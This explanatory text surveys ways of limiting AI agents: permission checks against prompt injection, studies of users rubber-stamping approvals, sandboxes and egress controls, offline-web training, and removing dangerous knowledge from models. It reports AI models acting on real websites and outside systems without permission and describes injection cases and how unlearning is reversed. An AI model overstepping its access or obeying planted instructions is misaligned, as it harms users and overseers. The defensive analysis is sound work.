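Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks, and it never lowered task success by more than 2.92 points on a full benchmark. Its worst security result was on a variant of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on gpt-5.6-luna still succeeded. The team also searched for new attacks that adapted to the defence, and found successful ones for 21 of 30 targets without PACE and for none with it. With only 30 targets, however, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

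PACE lowered task success by about three points on the full AgentDyn benchmark. With the same model, success fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on the AgentDyn cases in a sample chosen to test PACE's parts separately. The sample had a different mix of tasks, so the loss evidently depends on which tasks an agent gets.

In the same experiment, task success on AgentDojo fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with only the first check, because so much of what an agent does is influenced by something it has read. PACE recovers most of the loss by restoring a blocked call if the second check finds that the user authorized it. However, the team's strongest proofs apply to a stricter version that never restores blocked calls, while all the experiments used the version that does.

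### Why operators grant too much

Each of these systems needs someone to describe the task in advance, in a policy, a contract or a precise request. But an agent asked to find out why a payment failed may need the mail archive, the bank's records or the accounting software, and nobody knows which until it has started looking. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, operators therefore usually give an agent every tool its role might need, and the agent holds all of them during every task.

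Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, notes that people who write policies may also grant too many permissions in order to avoid support tickets.

Users who set their own permissions behave similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of its coding agent's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these permissions covered a whole interpreter, such as Python, which amounts to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

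Silverlock proposes that operators write one template for each kind of task, with permissions that shrink as the task proceeds. For example, an agent that compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers may contact the processor to get the report. Once the agent has received it, the software removes that access before the model sees any of the data. If a ledger contains a hidden instruction to send the account history to the processor, the agent can't carry it out, although the same call would have been allowed before the report arrived.

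Operators could also correct the templates using records of which permissions agents used. However, an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and a repeatedly refused request may come from an attacker who hopes it will start to look routine. In Silverlock, a person therefore decides on each change, and changes apply only to later tasks.

### Approval fatigue

The other way to handle unforeseen needs is to ask the user when they arise. But users soon stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused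 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also published the study to promote an automatic replacement for these requests. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

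People are better at catching dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. The average player caught two threats in three, but about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. In ordinary work, a user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

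Fatigue may not be the only cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also mentions pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may therefore be supervising differently.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether asking people for general rules in advance works better than interrupting them to approve each action. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

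The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then they usually approved the requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Fewer requests did not make them more careful, although a session of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

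Anthropic has since made a classifier the default for most Claude Code users. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, far more than the testers did, and its performance did not decline over a long session. Like any classifier, it is not a built-in limit, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. People may review better when the decisions are larger, since users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

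## What do isolated machines and networks add?

A permission check such as PACE examines an agent's call before it runs, but if the call starts a script, it may be hard to tell from the call what the script will do. Limits inside a programming language are also incomplete. Scala's compiler can't check an external command, and a program that gets past the smolagents executor has every permission of the user's account.

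Engineers therefore put a second boundary around the whole running program and enforce it with software outside that program. This boundary applies to a Python script, a shell command and a compiled program, because all of them reach the disk and the network by the same routes. But it is much coarser than the limits inside the program. A network filter can stop the contracts agent from contacting strangers, but it can't replace the labels that keep one supplier's prices out of a message to another.

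Suppose the company now lets the contracts agent run any Python program, because its analysts' scripts need `pandas`. The agent also needs today's exchange rate from the central bank and supplier records from an online accounting service that requires a key. The company can build its outer boundary in layers.

### Rules in the operating system

To read a disk or send data, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. For example, it calls `openat` to open a file or `connect` to contact another machine. The kernel normally checks only whether the user's account has permission, so a script runs with ambient authority, meaning it can do anything the account is allowed to do.

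Linux has two features that restrict what a sandboxed program can do. One, seccomp, lets a process give the kernel a list of permitted system calls. If the list omits `connect`, no program in the sandbox can use that call to open a network connection. But seccomp can examine only the numbers passed with a call. A file's name is text stored elsewhere in memory, so seccomp can't allow one file and refuse another.

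The other feature, Landlock, restricts access to files. A small launcher gives the kernel a list of allowed folders, applies the restriction to itself and then starts the agent's script. The script and every program it starts inherit the restriction, which they can later tighten but not loosen. NVIDIA uses Landlock in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, to stop an agent from reading cloud credentials and the keys that log a user into other machines. If the contracts agent's script imports `os` and runs a command to print the payroll, the command starts, but the kernel blocks it from opening the file.

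The company has to trust the kernel and whoever wrote the list. A list that includes the employee's whole home folder protects little.

### Containers share a kernel

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives its own view of the machine, with separate files, running programs and network connections. Docker is the best-known software for creating containers. The contracts agent's container might hold Python, three contracts and an empty folder for the summary. The payroll isn't in the container, so nobody has to write a rule forbidding access to it.

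Containers can also cap the memory and processor time a program uses, whatever the program is doing. This is more reliable than smolagents' method of counting operations. The sandboxes OpenAI hosts for developers have two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory by default.

Containers are vulnerable because they all make their system calls to the host machine's kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine runs only part of it. An error in that part could give a program in one container access to the host, and from there to every other container on it. Isolation also depends on the container's settings. For example, developers often connect a folder on the host to the container so that the agent can work on real files, and the agent can then change everything in that folder.

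### Virtual machines have their own kernel

A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, including a processor, a disk and a network card, and runs its own operating system. When the agent's script makes a system call, the kernel inside the virtual machine handles it. An error in that kernel could give an attacker control of the virtual machine, which contains only the contracts and the agent's tools. To reach the host, the attacker would need a second error, either in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the processor features it relies on.

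Ordinary virtual machines imitate many devices, and each device adds code that the agent's programs can interact with. A micro virtual machine (microVM) imitates only a few, so there is less code to trust and it starts quickly. The open-source project Kata Containers runs containers inside such machines, so developers can keep their usual container tools. gVisor, also open source, is a compromise between ordinary containers and virtual machines. It handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program, which makes far fewer requests to the host's kernel than the container would.

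OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing environments, such as virtual machines, with a separate one for each user or job that must not share data. Otherwise, an agent comparing one client's contracts might find files from another client's job.

A virtual machine does not by itself restrict network access. If its virtual network card is connected to the open internet, the agent can still send the contracts to anyone.

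### Limits on outgoing traffic

A firewall outside the virtual machine can drop every connection except those on an allowlist. Developers then avoid the all-or-nothing choice they faced with the `requests` library in smolagents. The agent can use any web library, but its traffic reaches only the central bank and the accounting service.

Simple firewalls filter traffic by numerical address, but thousands of unrelated websites may share one address. Many companies therefore add a proxy, a server that makes web requests on a program's behalf, and set the firewall to block any traffic that doesn't go through it. The proxy can check the name of the site. If it also decrypts the traffic, it can check the whole request and, for example, allow the agent to read only the bank's page of exchange rates. But a proxy that decrypts traffic can read every secret that passes through it, so it becomes a sensitive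 part of the trusted base.

OpenShell's network rules also specify which program may make each connection. If a rule allows only the version-control program `git` to contact a code-hosting site, a Python script in the same sandbox can't contact it. This is NVIDIA's description of its own product. The rule's protection also depends on how limited the permitted program is. An agent that chooses the instructions for `git` may be able to use it to upload a file.

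An allowlist of sites is weakest when a permitted site accepts material from anyone. If the company allows a file-sharing service so that the agent can fetch a template, a planted instruction could make the agent upload the contracts to a stranger's account on the same service. The firewall would allow the upload because the service is on the list. A proxy that inspects whole requests could block uploads, but only if someone had written a rule to do so.

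### Cloud permissions and keys the agent never holds

Many agents run on machines rented from a cloud provider, where most resources sit behind the provider's own permission system. Each machine typically has an identity, and any program on the machine can use that identity to read stored files or start further machines, which is ambient authority on a larger scale. A firewall that allows traffic to the provider's storage service doesn't distinguish the folder of contracts from the folder of payroll records, because both have the same network destination. The company should therefore give the agent's machine an identity that may read one folder and write to another, and rely on the provider's permission system to enforce this.

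The key for the accounting service needs different treatment. Developers often pass keys to programs as environment variables, but OpenAI warns that code written by an agent can read these. It advises developers to keep the real values in a vault, a store for secrets outside the sandbox. In a common design, the agent uses the key without ever holding it:

1. The agent's script sends a request to the accounting service with a placeholder where the key should be.
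2. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the destination is the accounting service.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key from the vault and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer goes back to the script without the key.

If a planted instruction then tells the agent to reveal the key, the agent can reveal only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. Someone who stole the real key could use it from another computer long after the agent has finished. Like the intermediary that Miller proposed for capabilities, the proxy lets the company withdraw access by switching it off.

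However, a deceived agent can still use the proxy to do anything the key allows. If the key permits payments, the thief in the previous section's example can trick the agent into making one without stealing the key. Keeping the key outside the sandbox complements limiting the key's permissions or checking each payment, but can't replace either.

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to the harness. Its *Sandbox Agents* describes a design in which commands run inside the sandbox, with access to selected files and narrow credentials, while the harness stays outside with the sign-in details, billing and audit logs. An agent that does something wrong then can't erase the record of it. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* adds that developers should design agents assuming that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft. Keeping the harness outside the sandbox also lets it restore the agent's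 work in a new sandbox if the first one fails.

If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model either. The contracts agent could run its scripts on a machine with no network at all, and the harness could fetch the exchange rate and copy it in. The harness would still send text to the model, possibly on another company's servers, so this protects the contracts from the agent's programs but not from the model's provider.

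### Training on a stored copy of the web

The strictest recent limit of this kind applies to models still in development. OpenAI's announcement *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes an "offline world" in which the company trains its most advanced models. The models now search and browse a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

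Both companies acted after their models had reached or affected outside systems without permission. For instance, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, though Anthropic says the incidents it describes had minimal effect. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI now requires limits on access to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts" to breach them, which is close to the definition of a built-in limit.

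The change affects reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In the earlier stage, a model only learns to predict stored text and takes no actions, but reinforcement learning for web tasks requires it to act while training is still shaping its behaviour. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A model might also be rewarded for a result it got by misusing a real website, which would make such misuse more likely. These reasons apply less strongly to released models, and OpenAI says that its research settings differ from those its customers use.

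In outline, an offline web works as follows:

1. Before training, software collects web pages, stores them and builds a searchable index.
2. The model sends a query to a search tool, which looks it up in the index and returns a list of results.
3. The model asks for one of the pages, and the tool returns the stored copy.
4. If there is no stored copy, the model receives an error.

The limit depends on the fourth step. An agent on the live web can leak text by putting it in the address of a page it requests, but a request for a stored page goes only to the developer's own machines. If the tool fetched missing pages from the live web, the agent could again leak text by requesting a page that nobody had stored.

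A stored copy therefore lets the model read web pages without being able to send data over the web, while a firewall's list of permitted sites can't fully prevent sending. In terms of the "lethal trifecta", a stored copy removes external communication through the web but not exposure to untrusted content. Stored pages may still contain prompt injections that could affect the model's answers.

### What a model can still practise

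Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Nach Hacks*, a German news report, explains that OpenAI built the offline web because its models still have to learn to search for information and use web applications. A stored copy should work well for much of this. The model can try different queries, judge which results to open and combine facts from several pages. The pages also stay the same between attempts, which makes it easier to compare two versions of a model.

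Web applications are harder to reproduce. A travel site has to respond when a user picks a date, and a saved page can't do that alone. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, says that OpenAI's models practise web-application tasks on stored content. For tasks with many possible choices, developers presumably also need a working imitation of the site's server. A model can then submit a form and learn from the response without the form reaching a real organisation.

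OpenAI sells a similar feature to some workplaces that use ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, quotes its definition as the use of "indexed and cached web content" in place of live search. The help page from OpenAI lists what users lose:

- They can't rely on the results being up to date.
- ChatGPT may be unable to open a particular page if no copy exists.
- The results are not strong evidence of what a page contained at a particular time.

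The last two drawbacks matter more for customers than in training, since a trainer can choose tasks that the stored pages cover. Being out of date could be a bigger problem in training, because a model that has practised only on stored pages has less experience of sites that change while it works, reject its login or load only half a page. Training staff can imitate some of these problems, but only the ones they think of. In evaluations, a score on stored pages may also overstate or understate how well an agent handles the live web.

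### Why full isolation is rare

Kurfürst (2026) reports in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* that, until recently, people at AI laboratories described cutting AI development off from the internet as almost unworkable. OpenAI has shown that it can remove live browsing from a model's training, but it has not disconnected the machines. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

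Isolation and monitoring both serve safety, but they conflict, because staff can't watch an agent or stop it remotely if its machine has no connection to them. Most isolated systems have a few such connections, and each adds to the trusted base.

| Connection | Why the isolated machine needs it | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Scoring software has to receive the model's answers. | The software must process any text safely, including text written to exploit it. |
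| Logging | Monitors need a record of what the agent does while it is still working. | The log service must accept records without giving the agent a route to other systems. |
| Sign-in | Staff and other machines have to prove who they are before they start or inspect a run. | The sign-in service must not grant the agent's machine more than its own permissions. |
| Software packages | The agent's programs need libraries. | The package server must provide nothing but packages, and the packages must be harmless. |

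Some of these connections can be temporary. In its hosted sandboxes, OpenAI prepares the packages before the agent starts. A company that does the same can close the connection to the package server before its agent reads the first contract. Silverlock recommends removing permissions in this way once a task no longer needs them. Measurement can often wait until the agent has finished and someone has copied its answers to another machine, but logging has to happen during the run if people want to be able to stop the agent before it finishes.

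Even a strict allowlist for a hosted agent has to include some supporting services. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI tells developers to permit only approved destinations, including the hosts that its own software for running commands needs.

The connections are particularly risky when many isolated machines share one service, because an error in that service could affect all of them. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes several responses. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing permissions. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which would include many scoring programs. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to reach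 the internet or another internal network.

The October arrangement follows the same principle. 林 describes a sandbox that restricts files and processes, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and limits at the edges of the network and the cloud account. An attacker would have to get past several layers, but the layers add less protection if they depend on the same kernel or the same administrator's settings.

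### What stricter isolation costs

For an agent that compares three contracts, isolation takes little effort. A local container starts quickly, and the analysts' scripts run unchanged if the container includes their libraries. Staff spend most of the effort writing the lists of files and sites and correcting them when a legitimate task fails.

The cost is far greater for a laboratory that runs many kinds of experiments on shared machines. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. Right after the incident that prompted the work, it stopped research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

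OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the post appeared. The strictest rules applied to all cyber-related work and to Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity ability. Some of Astra's training met those rules, but a significant number of jobs remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. A second pause in September lasted 11 days.

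Isolation was only one cause of these delays. During the August pause, OpenAI also extended its monitoring and wanted more evidence of the models' alignment before it began the largest run. The post estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. That figure doesn't include the cost of virtual machines, network controls or the engineers who moved the experiments.

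OpenAI has an interest in showing that it takes safety seriously, and readers can't check its account of what it lost by pausing training. But a company in a close race with its competitors has little reason to pause for show. According to IANS, OpenAI will keep its models off the live internet until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access.

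## Can a limit be built into the model itself?

All the limits described so far are outside the model. Even a model trained on a stored copy of the web retains what it learned from those pages, and later users can ask it for that information. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself, so that it has none to reveal.

This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's harness, classifiers or sandbox. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on text they choose. If the model lacks certain knowledge, it will still lack it after the download, at least until somebody teaches it to the model.

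### Stunting and specialised systems

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word "stunting" for limiting an AI system's intellect or its access to information. For example, developers could run the system on slow hardware or tell it little about the outside world. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because too little stunting may leave the system dangerous and too much makes it useless. A very intelligent system might also infer a great deal from very little data, such as the design of its own code.

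In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes separating the ability to learn from knowledge. Developers would have an advanced AI system produce the smallest system that can still learn anything. Vocabulary, history and biology take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner would contain none of them. Developers would then teach each copy only what its task needs, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might learn enough engineering to design hypersonic aircraft but nothing about politics. Developers could reset each copy to a saved version after every task so that it doesn't accumulate information from its work. They could also combine copies with different knowledge to solve broader problems, though Drexler warns that the combination might be risky even if each copy is safe.

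*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) adds that a system's outputs will not contain information that was missing from everything it received in training and in use. Inference can extend what a system knows, but only within limits: "A Wikipedia article cannot be inferred from language-free knowledge ..." But what a system could infer from ordinary knowledge of the world is, according to the 2015 report, "extraordinarily hard to judge".

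AI companies instead mostly trained general models on a large part of the web, for good reasons. Drexler himself points out in his 2019 report that broad knowledge improves a narrow service such as translation, and that a system with a narrow task need not have narrow knowledge. Researchers have therefore recently tried to remove a small, dangerous part of what a general model would learn.

### Filtering the training data

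The simplest method is to delete the dangerous texts before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. This cleared more than 90% of documents very cheaply.
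2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

The whole filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

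To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and created another version without visible options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

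The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the specialist papers, in about 10,000 steps, to teach them the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas fine-tuning had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker with those resources could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, because WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their papers and questions.

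Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They tested the same published models under different conditions and found that the filtered models' measured advantage could vanish or even reverse. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a filtered model knows less when it is released, but not that it will be slow to learn the filtered material.

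Filtering whole documents is also imprecise. A news report about Syria may contain one sentence on how a parasite spreads, and the filter has to keep or discard the entire report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked medical words and phrases, and each marked token was replaced with a placeholder that the model didn't learn to predict. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less damage to biology than removing whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology.

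A model trained without certain knowledge may still answer questions that require it. When asked about dry lips, one filtered model replied that they can be a symptom of cancer. Developers may therefore want to train the model to refuse such questions. Rathi and Radford found that this worked well after token filtering: the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

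Some released models have had their training data filtered, but outsiders can't judge how well. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic filtering.

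### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter needs accurate labels, which are expensive to produce for billions of documents. Filtering also leaves the developer with only the limited model, although vaccine researchers may have good reasons to want the full one. A second group of methods lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines that knowledge to weights that the developer can later remove.

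In each training step, the model predicts some text, and the software calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to improve the prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) multiplied parts of this calculation by a mask that depended on the text. A one in the mask let the gradient through and a zero blocked it, so the researchers could choose which region of the network learned from which text.

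Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make biology removable. In each layer, they reserved a small part of the network for biology and left the rest for general knowledge. Each article's label determined which weights it could use and change:

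| Label of the article | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Not biology | General weights only | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The first rule keeps labelled biology out of the general weights. The second trains the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the team deleted the biology knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero. The model's remaining general knowledge was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing.

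The main advantage over filtering is that this method tolerates some wrong labels. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and made Spanish removable, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once training on the labelled stories had stored some Spanish in the reserved weights, training on the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed those weights too. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

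Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one training run. The team compared five of these combinations with five separately filtered models, which performed about as well but cost five times as much to train. Roland and colleagues relate this to least privilege. A virologist could get the virology module and nobody else would. The model would still contain the knowledge, so the limit would depend on the provider's software switching on the right modules for each user. The knowledge is missing only if the provider deletes the module before releasing the model.

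These methods require training a model from the beginning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start with a finished model of a common type called a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, moves dangerous knowledge as follows:

1. It finds the experts that dangerous text uses much more than ordinary text does, adds copies of them to the model and weakens the originals.
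2. It continues training. Dangerous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text only the old ones. The router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. It removes the new experts and suppresses some of the dangerous knowledge left in the rest of the model.

On Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights, this method lowered the score on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad test of knowledge by less than three points. Jin and colleagues then gave the model 250 million tokens of ordinary further training. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best of nine rival methods, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. This result is the most practical because it involves a modern model that people use, but ordinary further training is a milder test than the deliberate reteaching in *Deep Ignorance*.

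### Removing knowledge after training

The nine rival methods were all forms of unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. A popular method called RMU pushes the model's internal processing of dangerous text towards a random pattern, while leaving its processing of other text unchanged. Unlearning takes much less computing power than training a new model, and the results look good at first, but it has proved easy to reverse.

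*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on dangerous biology and chemistry, and none prevented relearning once the testers tried enough training settings. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reached the same conclusion about its own method and earlier ones. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on a few texts about the removed subject or a related one fully restored the knowledge, and training on biology also restored some of the model's knowledge of cyberattacks. Unlearned behaviour can also return quickly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model deceived in about 4% of cases after ten examples that retaught deception, but in more than 80% after 25.

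The likely reason is that unlearning blocks access to knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around what a model can do. The facts and the connections between them remain in the weights, so a little training is enough to reach them again, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the facts themselves.

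In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows, for this study and that of Shilov and colleagues, how many tokens of further training each model needed before it predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did.

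| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering with suppression during training | not tested | 2.09 million |

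Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which may explain why it does slightly better than filtering in their column. Document filtering withstood at least 85 million tokens of training in one column's experiment but only 100,000 in the other's. The subjects and models differed, and Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the fastest training settings for each model. A developer therefore can't assume that its own model would have the protection shown in either column. Suppression during training raised the relearning required to 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as much as for filtering alone, but that is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training.

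Unlearning is more useful for a model that people can use only through the developer's service, since they can't retrain it in secret. If the service lets customers fine-tune the model, the developer can remove the knowledge again afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that this takes little compute.

### When useful and harmful knowledge overlap

All these methods need a boundary around the dangerous subject, and any useful knowledge inside it is lost too. Shilov and colleagues compared two filters for Wikipedia. One removed only biology articles, while the other also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, where much biology appears. The stricter filter removed more biology. Both filters made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects, but the stricter one did much more damage.

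Imperfect classifiers add to the loss. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but they would not help where the same knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses. Knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons, and a programmer looking for a security flaw to repair needs much the same skills as an attacker. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate such abilities cleanly.

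Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which developers could filter out, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere.

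### Looking facts up and working them out

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When they put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles how the model processes dangerous text, stopped models from using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

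This weakness is useful to a provider that runs the model itself. The provider can keep the dangerous material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, so the limit is an ordinary permission check on the database.

A model might also work out missing facts from what it still knows, but how far it can get depends on the kind of fact. No system can guess the vocabulary of a language it has never encountered, to use Drexler's example. Much of biology is similar, since scientists learn by experiment which mutation makes a virus spread more easily. In mathematics, by contrast, a good enough reasoner can derive a missing theorem. Cybersecurity is closer to mathematics than to biology, because a model that has read nothing about attacks but understands programs well could find a flaw by studying the code.

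The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this danger. Their models had at most 6.9 billion weights, and most had far fewer. Those in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions or in long reasoning. They failed to answer questions about missing facts, but they would have been poor at deriving those facts anyway.

### What changes as models grow

Some of these problems shrink as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model improves at medical text mainly by learning ordinary English,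 which filtering doesn't remove, whereas a large one improves by learning medicine.

Labelling errors affect selective gradient masking and filtering differently. With selective gradient masking, the share of unlabelled Spanish that reached the general weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these models is tiny. Filtering may need better labels as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research that found the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly the same as the model and its training data grow. A filter that misses one dangerous document in a thousand would leave more of them in a larger collection.

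The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to retrain in a missing ability. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same 500,000 tokens, which restored less of the ability in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, however, a filtered model with 113 million weights needed 130,000 tokens to catch up, while one with a billion weights needed 100,000. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to catch up. Larger models may have more to relearn, but they also learn faster.

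A more capable model is almost certainly better at looking facts up and working them out. It understands difficult papers better, combines several sources and needs fewer hints. The overlap between useful and harmful knowledge depends mainly on the subject, so improving the model neither causes nor removes it.

### Why missing knowledge limits people better than agents

Someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon is looking for expertise they lack. If the model has never learned the subject, they must find the right papers themselves and put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little, because anyone with a search tool could use it without the model. That seems too optimistic, since a model can also explain a paper that its user doesn't understand. But the user still has to know what to look for, and some of the most dangerous details may not be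 public.
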